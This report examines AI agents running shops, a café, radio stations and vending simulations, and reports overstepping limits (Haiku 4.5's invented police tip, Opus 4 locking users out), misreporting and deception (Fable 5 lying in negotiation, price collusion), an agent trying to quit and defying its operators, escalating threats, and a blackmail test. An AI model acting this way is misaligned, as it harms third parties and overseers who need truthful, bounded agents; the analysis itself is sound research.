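Luna wrote its employee handbook six days before it hired anyone, according to TechFeed's Japanese digest of a report by the news site The Decoder. Under the handbook's attendance rule, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal.

One worker then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals. The rule required a written warning after three, so even those six were enough for one if they fell close enough together.

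Andon Labs' explanation is that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. To enforce its rule, Luna needed both the rule and a count of late arrivals, but it had lost the rule and kept a poor record of the arrivals. An agent that sees one late arrival at a time, with no rule to compare it with, may well treat each one as minor.

Luna did react to events as they happened. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how the same worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker told Luna they were going to the store when no one else was there to watch the shop, and Luna replied "STOP". According to The Next Web, Luna also spent months warning the worker and arranging extra training, but took no action under the worker's contract.

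But forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Luna was also a lenient manager, and might have ignored the rule even if it had remembered it. It had told employees not to worry about being late, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), a summary of *Time* magazine's report on the case. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), a colleague of the dismissed worker said this was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity".

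### Who decided on the dismissal

The dismissal became news in August 2026 but took place in July, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Time* report. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reported that Luna was by then running on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The dismissal began when an Andon Labs employee asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines. Luna found the handbook, noticed how often the worker had been late and recommended a formal warning. The employee answered that the worker had already had several warnings in person, and asked Luna to consider whether this was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal and advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human told the worker after people at Andon Labs had reviewed the recommendation.

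Andon Labs calls this the first known case of an AI boss firing a human employee, and acknowledges that its own input was a "leading question". Luna chose dismissal after a person raised the subject, told it about the earlier warnings and hinted at the answer. Andon Labs, as the legal employer, could have refused. Lukas Petersson said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. He thought a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner.

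Luna's first recommendation is the best evidence that it had really forgotten the rule. After rereading the handbook, it proposed a formal warning, as the handbook prescribed, so it could apply the rule once it had found it. This evidence is weakened, though, because an employer who asks a manager to look up the lateness rules has already made it fairly obvious that the manager should act.

Andon Labs later replayed the scenario with other models and reported that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. The replays help predict what an AI manager will decide once someone asks, but they are much less useful for predicting whether it will look up the rule unprompted, which Luna failed to do for months.

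Luna then moved quickly to replace the unreliable worker. Barmann reports that it recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed their first scheduled interview. Luna may have forgotten the missed interview or disregarded it.

### Mona's orders

Mona, the Gemini agent at Andon Café in Stockholm, made so many strange purchases that the baristas displayed them to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". It held 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk, among other things. Hanna Petersson blamed the agent's limited context window, which probably explains some of the ordering problems, but the best-known purchases have other causes.

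In the most likely case of forgetting, Mona placed ten separate orders for disposable goods with one supplier within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The agent may have been unable to see its earlier orders, though two days is a short time in which to forget nine of them. It may instead have ordered each item as soon as it thought of it, without considering delivery costs.

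Bread was a more persistent problem. AP reported that on some days Mona ordered far too much, and on others it missed the bakeries' daily deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Mona had set up the bakery accounts itself and met the deadline on other days, so it must have had that information at some point. When it missed the deadline, it either failed to find the information or failed to act on it in time. A language model has no sense of time passing between steps, so even with an accurate note about the bakery, it can order too late unless a message or an alarm prompts it before the deadline.

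In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. None of the accounts mentions anyone telling Mona about the missing stove beforehand, so this looks like a fact it never learned rather than one it forgot. Andon Labs had told Mona to work out the operational details for itself, and it could have asked the baristas on Slack, who knew what was in the kitchen.

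Mona's application for outdoor seating had the same weakness. It included a sketch that Mona had made without ever seeing the street outside the café, and the police, who handle these permits, sent the application back for revision. Mona had lacked the information it needed for the sketch, rather than forgotten it.

Ordering canned tomatoes was simply a bad idea. Mona had correctly noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. It had designed the menu itself, and the only other thing it needed to know was that canned tomatoes are wet and make a poor filling for a fresh sandwich, which a modern language model surely knows.

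These causes call for different remedies. A longer context window or a running list of open orders might have prevented the ten deliveries, and an alarm might have helped with the bread. A list of the kitchen equipment would have prevented the mistake with the eggs. The tomatoes would probably have arrived anyway, unless a person had to approve the order first.

### The return of the discount codes

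Claudius, the shopkeeper at Anthropic's office in 2025, broke a promise about prices. It was giving Anthropic employees a 25% discount when one of them pointed out that they made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius may have forgotten its no-discount policy. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of that first phase, and doesn't mention whether Claudius recorded the policy in its notes. But customers were also constantly talking Claudius into discounts, and it was so accommodating that it might have given in even with its announcement still in its context. It had adopted the policy because a customer argued for it, so it is not surprising that it dropped the policy when other customers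 wanted discounts.

A note would solve only the first of these problems. The checkout software could solve the second by rejecting discount codes, no matter how persuasive the customers were.

The table sets out how far each commitment got.

| Commitment | Written down? | Found again? | Applied in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for Andon Market's first days | Reports differ | Not in time, if there was a rota | No, but one worker came in at short notice |
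| Luna's rule on lateness | Yes, in the handbook | Only when a person asked | No, it came months late |
| The bakeries' daily deadline | Unknown | Unknown | Only on some days |
| Claudius's end to discount codes | Announced to customers; unknown whether it was in the notes | Unknown | It lapsed within days |

Luna's handbook is the only case where it is fairly clear which step failed, and it was the second step. The rule existed, Luna could read it, and Luna followed it after someone told it to look, much like the models in Nakayashiki's experiments. Andon Labs concludes more broadly from Luna's case that current agents follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting on their own initiative. More storage would help agents retain knowledge but would not help them act on their own initiative.

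### What the lapses cost, and who paid

Neither business closed because of these lapses. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that Andon Market was still open in December 2026 and that Luna was by then running on Claude Fable 5.2. But the shop was losing money. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in its first five months, and Lukas Petersson thinks Luna's leniency and weak business judgement may both have contributed. Setting up a shop is also expensive, so the forgotten rule can explain only part of the fall.

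In the 2025 simulation, a false belief about a delivery could stop a business for good. Luna's and Mona's mistakes didn't do that, partly because the models were newer and partly because people helped. A worker came in when Luna had no one to open the shop. The baristas took sandwiches off the menu when there was no bread, and told Mona why it couldn't cook the eggs. An Andon Labs employee referred Luna back to its handbook. The simulated agents had no such help, and it is hard to tell how long Luna or Mona would have lasted without it.

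This help took up people's time. One of Mona's deliveries arrived at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it. Mona also often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. In San Francisco, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline. The worker on duty couldn't take their money because no one had authorised staff to accept payments. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sent contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, and sometimes didn't reply. The mugs were broken when they arrived.

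The baristas knew they were working for an AI, but the suppliers who had to cancel Mona's mistaken orders and the police officers who received its sketch had not agreed to take part in an experiment. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) considers this unethical and argues that a human operator should stay involved in any outgoing action that affects other people.

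## Alarmed, threatening and repetitive messages

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier, Adrian Everett, of sending nothing. It first threatened legal action with 30 days' notice, a fairly normal step for a business that thinks a supplier has cheated it. Backlund and Petersson report that the notice periods then shrank, eventually to one second.

At message 1,460, Haiku gave Everett one second to pay $30,926.50. The sum had three parts:

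- $272.50 as a refund for the goods
- $154 for location fees, which is 77 days at $2
- $30,500 for "total business destruction"

The arithmetic is correct, but Everett owed none of the damages, which are 61 times the $500 that the business started with. He had delivered the goods, and Haiku would have had to pay the location fees anyway.

Haiku had reason to worry about money. After paying for the goods and 77 fees, it would have had $73.50 left, assuming no other income or spending. By the end of the run, the fees had used up its cash and it was threatening Everett with "total nuclear legal intervention". All five of Haiku's runs finished with a net worth of at least $264, including unsold stock. Since its cash was gone, nearly all of its net worth in this run must have been stock, presumably the same goods it accused Everett of keeping.

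Haiku's language and demands escalated while the facts of the dispute stayed the same. The threats couldn't have worked, because suppliers in the simulation answer the next day, too late for a one-second deadline. Haiku's own emails may have contributed to the escalation, since a business that has already sent a final notice has to send something stronger next time. An agent whose history contains a series of shrinking deadlines is also likely to keep shortening them.

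Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, also sent alarmed emails. Andon Labs, in a passage that Willison quotes, says that when Mona made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. The tone was too alarmed for an order of napkins, and several emails about one order are a nuisance. But Mona was right that there was a mistaken order to cancel, and the matter ended once the supplier cancelled it. Haiku's dispute could not end that way because Everett had nothing left to deliver.

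### Four radio stations

*We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes agents that had to keep writing for months with hardly anyone answering. In December 2025, Andon Labs gave four models a radio station each, $20 to buy songs, and the same instruction to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. It also told each agent that, as far as it knew, it would broadcast forever. The agents bought the music, planned the shows, wrote the commentary, answered callers and posts on X, and looked for sponsors.

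The Gemini station began well. Gemini 3 Pro introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with the story of George Harrison writing it in Eric Clapton's garden while skipping a meeting. After four days it was short of material and began pairing historical disasters with songs. After describing the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, it played "Timber" by Pitbull and Kesha. The model's reasoning shows that it chose the song for the line "it's going down", so this was a deliberate joke in terrible taste rather than a malfunction.

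On 17 December, Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and corporate jargon such as "structural recalibration" began to appear in the broadcasts. The catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" first appeared on 6 January. The station was using it 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes, by 14 January. By February every piece of commentary followed one template, with the same paragraph structure, the same sign-off and one of eight show names chosen by the time of day. The phrase was in 99% of broadcasts for 84 days in a row, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. Counted from the start of February, those 84 days end in late April, so the repetition apparently continued until Gemini 3 Flash's time at the station ended.

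Grok had trouble keeping its private reasoning out of its station's broadcasts. Mathematical typesetting code leaked into them, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". Grok also announced 56 degrees and clear skies about every three minutes for 84 days, or some 40,000 times. The report can't have been right for more than a fraction of that time, and Grok could have searched the web for the actual weather.

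The Claude station, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, went through a spiritual phase and also became politically radical. It broadcast the name of the victim of a Minneapolis shooting by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It also condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. Andon Labs thinks the choice of this event was "probably arbitrary" and that the station would have taken up a different cause if the news had been different.

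The station then began to talk about labour unions, strikes and work-life balance, and to question its own working conditions. In *We let AIs run radio stations*, a Hacker News discussion started by Lukas Petersson, a reader quotes Andon Labs as saying that the model did not think it was humane to have to work 24 hours a day, and tried to quit. In a long broadcast on 4 March, the model told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing" and directed them to real organisations that campaign for immigrants. Andon Labs sent automatic messages of encouragement to keep the station going. The model thought they came from an authority and became defiant, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in response to the automatic message in Vending-Bench.

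Very little went wrong at the GPT station. Its commentary was slow prose, closer to short stories than to radio patter, with details about producers and release years. It also avoided politics, mentioning real political figures or bodies 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. The Decoder puts its vocabulary diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, at 35%, well above the other stations. This measure falls as a text gets longer, so it only fairly compares samples of similar length, but the gap fits the style of the broadcasts.

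### How a phrase takes over

A catchphrase can spread in this way without anything new happening at the station. Suppose that an agent can see its last 20 announcements and that five of them end with "Stay in the manifest". If it uses the phrase in a quarter of its next announcements, the share stays the same. But if seeing those five examples makes it use the phrase slightly more often, say in eight of the next 20, it then sees eight examples, which makes the phrase more likely still. The growth stops when every announcement the agent can see ends with the phrase, which leaves it no other ending to copy.

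Researchers have mostly studied such loops inside single answers, where a model gets stuck repeating the same words. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces how this happens in reasoning models. A model chooses its next word using a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier word a weight. Most of the weight goes to the very beginning of the text and to the latest words. Once the latest words are themselves repetitions, they draw even more weight, and the model gives a higher probability to the same words coming next. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes the result as a low-entropy state, in which the model gives almost all the probability to a few continuations, so random sampling rarely produces anything else.

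Experiments on speech models are a closer comparison to the radio stations. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studies models that can listen and talk at the same time. The models mostly got stuck on short, common words such as "of", "yeah" and "okay". In one model, the word that later took over was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. The researchers then inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it in the next 20 seconds. "Stay in the manifest" also built up gradually, taking eight days to go from its first use to 229 uses a day.

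The comparison is limited because the repetition in these experiments came within seconds, while a radio agent writes separate messages with songs, searches and posts in between. Each action's result could bring something new into the text. Gemini 3 Flash received thousands of these results, so either its loop was fairly resistant to new information or the results were nearly as uniform as its commentary.

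According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. These models learn from examples full of backtracking and second thoughts, which are already cyclical. Researchers still disagree about the deeper cause. Some blame repetition in the training text, and others a property of the trained network, according to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026). Experiments that test for causes have to train their own models, so they cover only a few models.

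The usual remedy is to lower the probability of words that the model has already used. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) points out that a penalty strong enough to stop the loops also damages fluency and formatting. A strong penalty would be especially awkward on radio, where a DJ has to keep repeating the station's name and the word "by".

### What happened when the model changed

In May 2026, Andon Labs put a newer model, Grok 4.3, in charge of the Grok station, whose history was full of UFO jokes and reports of clear skies. The switch was a rough natural experiment, because if old wording were enough to keep a loop going, a new model that read it should have carried on in the same style.

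Only about 3% of Grok 4.3's 5,404 messages contained any spoken text, but Andon Labs found that it sounded more human than ever when it did speak. It then also got stuck in a loop. Listeners on Hacker News reported that the station kept announcing "All Blues" by Miles Davis with the same sentence, each time in a slightly different voice, and one of them found it still going five hours later. Petersson answered that the station was broken because Grok 4.3 "is not doing so well".

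So a new model can drop its predecessor's phrases and still get stuck, which suggests that a repetitive history is neither sufficient nor necessary for a loop. The Gemini station supports the idea that it isn't necessary. Its catchphrase appeared 20 days after Gemini 3 Flash took over, so Flash came up with the phrase itself and then copied it. The Claude station also became calmer after Claude Opus 4.7 took over in April.

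All of this evidence has limitations. How to interpret the Grok test depends on how much of the old text was still in the new model's context window. Andon Labs also moved all four stations to a different harness sometime before mid-May, so the model was not the only thing that changed. A commenter called jablongo objected more broadly that each station is a single run and may have ended up where it did by chance. That is a fair point about the personalities, since a second Claude station might have developed a different one. It is less convincing about the loops, since two of the four stations developed them, one under two different models.

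Andon Labs changed the harness because the stations made so little money. Barrett Media's *Andon Labs Experiment AI Agents Aren't Ready for Radio* (2026) reports that their combined revenue was only a few hundred dollars, and that the only sponsorship deal was the Gemini station's, worth $45 for a month of advertising. Andon Labs thinks the first harness was partly to blame. It kept the agents in a simple loop of picking a song, queuing it, writing commentary and checking X. The new harness, which also runs the shop and the café, gives the agents time for emails and longer tasks.

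The explanation is plausible for the business results, because an agent that spends every step on the next song will find few sponsors. It may also explain part of the repetition, since each round of the loop is almost identical to the last. But the GPT station ran in the same loop and kept its prose varied. It didn't find a sponsor either, so the quality of a station's broadcasts seems to have had little to do with its business results.

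### Alarm, repetition and a new mission

Haiku's emails, Grok's weather reports and the Claude station's protests are different problems, though all three could be called meltdowns. Haiku's emails got worse from one to the next, while Grok's reports stayed the same. The Claude station's messages were new and made sense, but they served a different purpose from the one Andon Labs had given it.

How alarmed a model becomes depends heavily on the situation. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested nine models on tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. Another model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. The average score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's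 Gemma and Gemini families.

In a follow-up, *Gemma Gets Help*, Shah tested whether Gemma was just copying its own tone. Shah took conversations in which Gemma had become frustrated, rewrote all its earlier replies to be calm, and then kept rejecting its answers. The frustration returned within five to seven turns. Shah concludes that the situation produces the frustration afresh each time and that it isn't carried over from the conversation history. By contrast, repeated phrases did depend on the history in Gumaan's experiments with failed tool calls, where rewording the earlier call removed most of the model's tendency to repeat it.

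The history still has some effect on how alarmed a model sounds. When Soligo and colleagues started models partway through an extremely distressed reply, none of them reliably calmed down. So apparently a model can get stuck in a tone within one message, while over many messages repeated rejection keeps bringing the tone back.

Haiku was in a similar position. Each day it faced another fee and, as it saw things, another refusal from Everett, whose answer it called evasive. If Haiku had reacted as Gemma did, deleting the threats from its history would have given Everett a few days without new ones, and an inventory list would have ended the dispute. But Haiku may not have reacted the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed almost entirely calm in the same tests as Gemma, though it is a much later model than Haiku.

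Changing the tone of the rejections didn't help Gemma much. It expressed no more frustration after insults than after a neutral "try again". Encouragement calmed it at first, but by the end of 20-turn conversations it expressed more frustration than under neutral rejection. The Claude station's defiant answers to Andon Labs' encouragement are a different case, but they also suggest that encouragement works less well than changing the situation.

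Shah also gave Gemma a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. By the twentieth turn, Gemma had used the command in 49% of the conversations about puzzles. It almost never used it when the user accepted its answers instead. This shows that a model can try to quit because of immediate pressure, without any general wish to stop. The Claude station's attempt could in principle have had the same cause, but Claude complained about endless work, not failure.

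Training can apparently remove the alarm. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer the calm reply over the frustrated one in 280 pairs. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss of ability on their tests. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah tried several ways of provoking the next generation, Gemma 4, and none worked. They also mention that the published safety report on the Mythos and Fable 5 models describes bursts of frustration, so some other models still have the problem.

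A change of mission is harder to judge because it can happen without a false belief. The agent running the Claude station was right that its system was designed to keep it performing, and its instructions said it would broadcast forever. They also told it to develop its own personality, and playing protest songs is a reasonable format for a station. Its instructions even allowed it to spend its budget on those songs, since the money was for buying music. The clear departure was its attempt to quit, since a station that is off the air can't turn a profit. Looking up a fact would not have changed the agent's mind, though it might have changed Haiku's. Andon Labs would have had to give it different instructions, such as fixed hours or a limit on political content, or use a different model.

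### Whether "stressed" and "despair" describe anything

Backlund and Petersson write that Claude 3.5 Sonnet became "stressed" (their quotation marks) and that Gemini 1.5 Pro fell into despair. They were describing what the agents wrote and did. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic looked inside a model for something such words could refer to.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each story, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average for all emotions. The resulting pattern for each emotion is called a vector. They could measure how strongly a vector was present when the model processed other texts, or add it to the model's activity to see what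 changed.

The vector for "desperate" makes the words "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and both would fit easily into Haiku's emails. It also grew stronger when the model kept failing the tests in a programming task it could not solve honestly. The researchers tested whether the vector affected behaviour in a scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the vector raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero.

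By 2026 there was good evidence that a word like "desperate" can describe a real pattern inside a model that helps cause its behavior. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that adding such vectors had the expected effect in all nine small models tested, so the method isn't limited to Claude. It's reasonable to suspect that something similar was active in Haiku when it wrote to Everett, but this is a guess, because Haiku is an older model and the measurements come from other models.

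The vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found mainly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who gets bad news stays sad for a while, even when reading something cheerful. The model uses the same vectors for itself, for the user and for characters in a story. If a model seems angry throughout a conversation, it may be bringing up the same concept again at each step, perhaps by looking back at the earlier text. On this account, Haiku read about the dispute every day and worked out again how the writer of such emails would sound, rather than staying angry for 77 days.

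The experiments don't show that a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues make no such claim. Soligo and colleagues can't tell whether Gemma's replies reflect a coherent inner state, role-play or phrases learned from frustrated people. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a comment from a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether the findings can teach us anything about emotion in biological brains.

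An agent's wording is an unreliable sign of its internal state, which makes it harder to supervise. When the researchers suppressed the "calm" vector, the model cheated more often on the programming tasks and wrote outbursts in capitals, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they strengthened the "desperate" vector instead, it also cheated more often, but its messages could read as composed, so a supervisor might not get the kind of warning that Haiku's capital letters gave.

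## Reporting minor disputes to police and regulators

Claude 3.5 Haiku kept sending its threats to the same supplier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the run where it wrongly believed it had closed its business, kept looking for someone with more authority. In the excerpts that Backlund and Petersson published, it emailed the imaginary "Executive Team", then "All Concerned Parties", then "All Departments" (financial, technical, legal and executive), and finally the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with copies to the legal department, financial services and the executive team.

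A business with one vending machine has no such departments. The FBI center is real, but it never received Sonnet's email, which existed only inside the simulation.

### How a $2 fee became a cybercrime

At message 311, Sonnet still correctly called the $2 charge a "daily fee", though it described the fee as unauthorized. By message 359, it was calling the charge an "unauthorized automated seizure of funds" through a "compromised vending machine system".

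Once Sonnet had mistaken the daily $2 fee for theft, it probably reasoned that the theft was automated, because the charge came every day without anyone doing anything, and that it was a cybercrime, because it went through a computer system. The FBI has a center for reporting cybercrimes. Each step more or less follows from the one before, but the only new fact in the published messages is that the simulation took another $2, as it had on earlier days. The excerpts leave out the 47 messages in between, in which Sonnet may have noticed more fees, but more $2 fees wouldn't have been evidence that anyone had broken into the system.

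Sonnet wrote to the executives, got no answer and then went to the FBI, which is the order a responsible whistleblower would follow. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a common rule that employees should report inside the organisation first and go outside only if the internal process doesn't respond. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, a 2026 study of people who reported wrongdoing, found that they tended to turn to more independent, external bodies over time. But the executives Sonnet wrote to were imaginary, so their silence was no reason to go to the FBI, and a rule about internal reporting only helps an agent that knows who it works for.

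### What would justify a report

A shop manager who is thinking of contacting the police or a regulator can ask five questions:

1. Is the fact established?
2. Is the harm serious?
3. Have the other party and the owner had a chance to explain?
4. Is the manager authorised to make such a report?
5. What happens if the report is wrong?

How much to check before reporting something depends on the harm that a delay or a mistake could do. Someone who smells smoke should call the fire brigade without first finding the fire or asking the owner, because a delay could be deadly and a false alarm does little harm. A disputed charge of $2 can wait while the manager finds out what it was for. Accusing a named person takes better evidence than reporting a broken window, because a mistake could do that person real harm.

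Sonnet's report fails on every question. Sonnet could have checked the first one by trying to do some business, since its tools still worked. Even if the fee had been theft, a loss of $2 a day would have been a matter for the bank.

### Three disputes with more behind them

Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, had much better grounds for complaint. In a simulation by Andon Labs, a supplier took its payment and then went bankrupt. Fable 5 threatened to complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection in the United States, and to California's attorney general. Andon Labs thought the threat was perhaps reasonable.

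The threat was unlikely to achieve much, even though the loss was real this time and both offices take complaints about businesses that keep customers' money. Going bankrupt is not a crime in itself, and a customer of a bankrupt company normally has to claim the money back alongside the other creditors. A regulator might be interested if the supplier had taken the order knowing it couldn't deliver.

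It is also hard to know how seriously Fable 5 meant the threat. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor while negotiating. The model also often reasoned that it was in a simulation. The threat to call in regulators may have been another negotiating tactic, though a weak one against a supplier with no money left. Either way, this was an ordinary commercial dispute and not a derailment, since Fable 5 understood what had happened to its order, which Sonnet never did.

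In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took part in a round of Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the simulation in which several agents run competing vending machines and can email each other. Sol complained repeatedly to the management, which was inactive, rather than to outside authorities. The first complaint was sensible and did no harm, but sending more made less sense once it was clear that nobody was acting on them.

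Sol was also in a weak position to complain about its rivals. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), it had suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. One rival, Claude Opus 5, broke far more agreements than Sol did, so a complaint about broken promises could well have been accurate. But a manager asked to enforce a price-fixing deal should refuse, regardless of who broke it.

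According to Anthropic's account of the second phase of Claudius, the shopkeeper at its office, an employee claimed to have seen several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, but it didn't know who they were and had no way to find out. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and began to negotiate an hourly wage.

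Claudius responded to shoplifting by offering to hire someone at $10 an hour, which would have broken employment law because it is well below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it backed down and said the plan would need its CEO's approval anyway.

Claudius was right to take the claim seriously, since shoplifting is common. But it had only one customer's word, in an office where people regularly tried to trick it. Comparing the stock with the sales records would have shown whether anything was missing. The employee was able to object and stop the plan because Claudius had asked for help in a Slack channel that other people could read, whereas Sonnet had nobody to correct it. Claudius had also written to Anthropic's security staff in the first phase, but it was confused about its own identity at the time.

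### A false tip about a real killing

These agents all stayed within a simulation or an office, but Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted a real police department during an Anthropic test unrelated to running a business. Its job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

On 18 July 2026, one of these pages was about an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. It was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form and submitted it at about 11:30 p.m. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description in the area" around a street named on the page. The model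 had seen nobody, and the page didn't describe the perpetrator.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out forms in general, which leaves a little room to argue that the model followed its instructions. But a false witness statement can waste detectives' time or direct them to an innocent person, so it is reasonable to call it destructive even though it doesn't damage the website.

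The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

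Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. In the Philadelphia case, that was luck, because the spam label kept the tip from the detectives, while Anthropic's own monitoring missed it for more than two months. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

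Anthropic describes most of the incidents in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because nothing was blocking the model. It had to perform a task on a page that was an appeal for witnesses, and it made one up when it could have summarised the page. Unlike Sonnet, it probably had no false belief about a crime. It seems to have treated the form as an exercise and filled it in with invented details.

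The table applies the five questions to each case.

| Case | Fact established? | Serious harm? | Others asked first? | Authorised? | Cost of an error outside a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's report to the FBI | No, the business was open | No, $2 a day | Only imaginary offices | No sign of it | Investigators' time |
| Fable 5's threat to complain | Yes | Moderate, a lost payment | Unknown | Arguably, as the buyer | Small, unless it files a complaint |
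| Sol's complaints | Unclear | Lost sales at most | Yes, it went to management | Yes | A nuisance for management |
| Claudius's plans for thieves | No, one person's claim | No, some snacks | It asked the person who told it | No | False accusations, an underpaid guard |
| Haiku 4.5's tip | No, it was made up | The killing was, but the model knew nothing about it | No | Not for a false statement | A misled murder investigation |

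The first question would have stopped Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 but not Fable 5, and perhaps it shouldn't have stopped Fable 5.

### Why agents write such reports

One explanation is that Sonnet acted on a false belief that its business had closed. A person who had really closed a business and kept losing money to an automatic charge would be right to complain. On this view, Sonnet's attitude to crime was fine, and it would not have written to the FBI if it had known the business was open.

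That explains why Sonnet complained, but not why it chose the FBI over $2, and it doesn't apply to Haiku 4.5 at all.

A second explanation is that the models were imitating complaints and reports in their training data, which includes formal notices, legal threats and letters to regulators. People who write such letters tend to complain first, then send a final notice, copy in the legal department and announce a report to the authorities. Once an agent's history contains a few of these letters, the model becomes likely to write the next one in the sequence.

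The best evidence for this explanation is that some details suit the type of letter but not the situation. Sonnet copied its report to a legal department, which a one-machine business wouldn't have. Haiku 4.5 wrote of someone "matching the description" when there was no description, presumably because witnesses often use that phrase. But nobody has tested the explanation on these cases, and a model could also use a stock phrase to express a conclusion it had reached another way.

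A third explanation is that a model's training can make it more inclined to act against wrongdoing, and differences between the models give this some support. In the original Vending-Bench, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro also misunderstood their deliveries, but neither accused anyone of a crime in the published excerpts. The two models that turned to the law, Sonnet and Haiku, both came from Anthropic. The evidence is thin because Backlund and Petersson published only a few excerpts, and two models from one company share much besides their ethical training.

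### What tests of whistleblowing have found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on safety tests run before their release, gives stronger evidence that models will contact authorities unasked. Anthropic put Opus 4 in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line and told it to take initiative. The model frequently took bold action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. Earlier models had also done this, but less readily. Anthropic warned that such interventions could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

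Sonnet's report to the FBI, written a few months earlier, is an extreme example of that kind of misfire. But Sonnet had been instructed to run a vending machine, while Opus 4 had instructions that encouraged bold action and was reacting to real, serious wrongdoing in its scenario.

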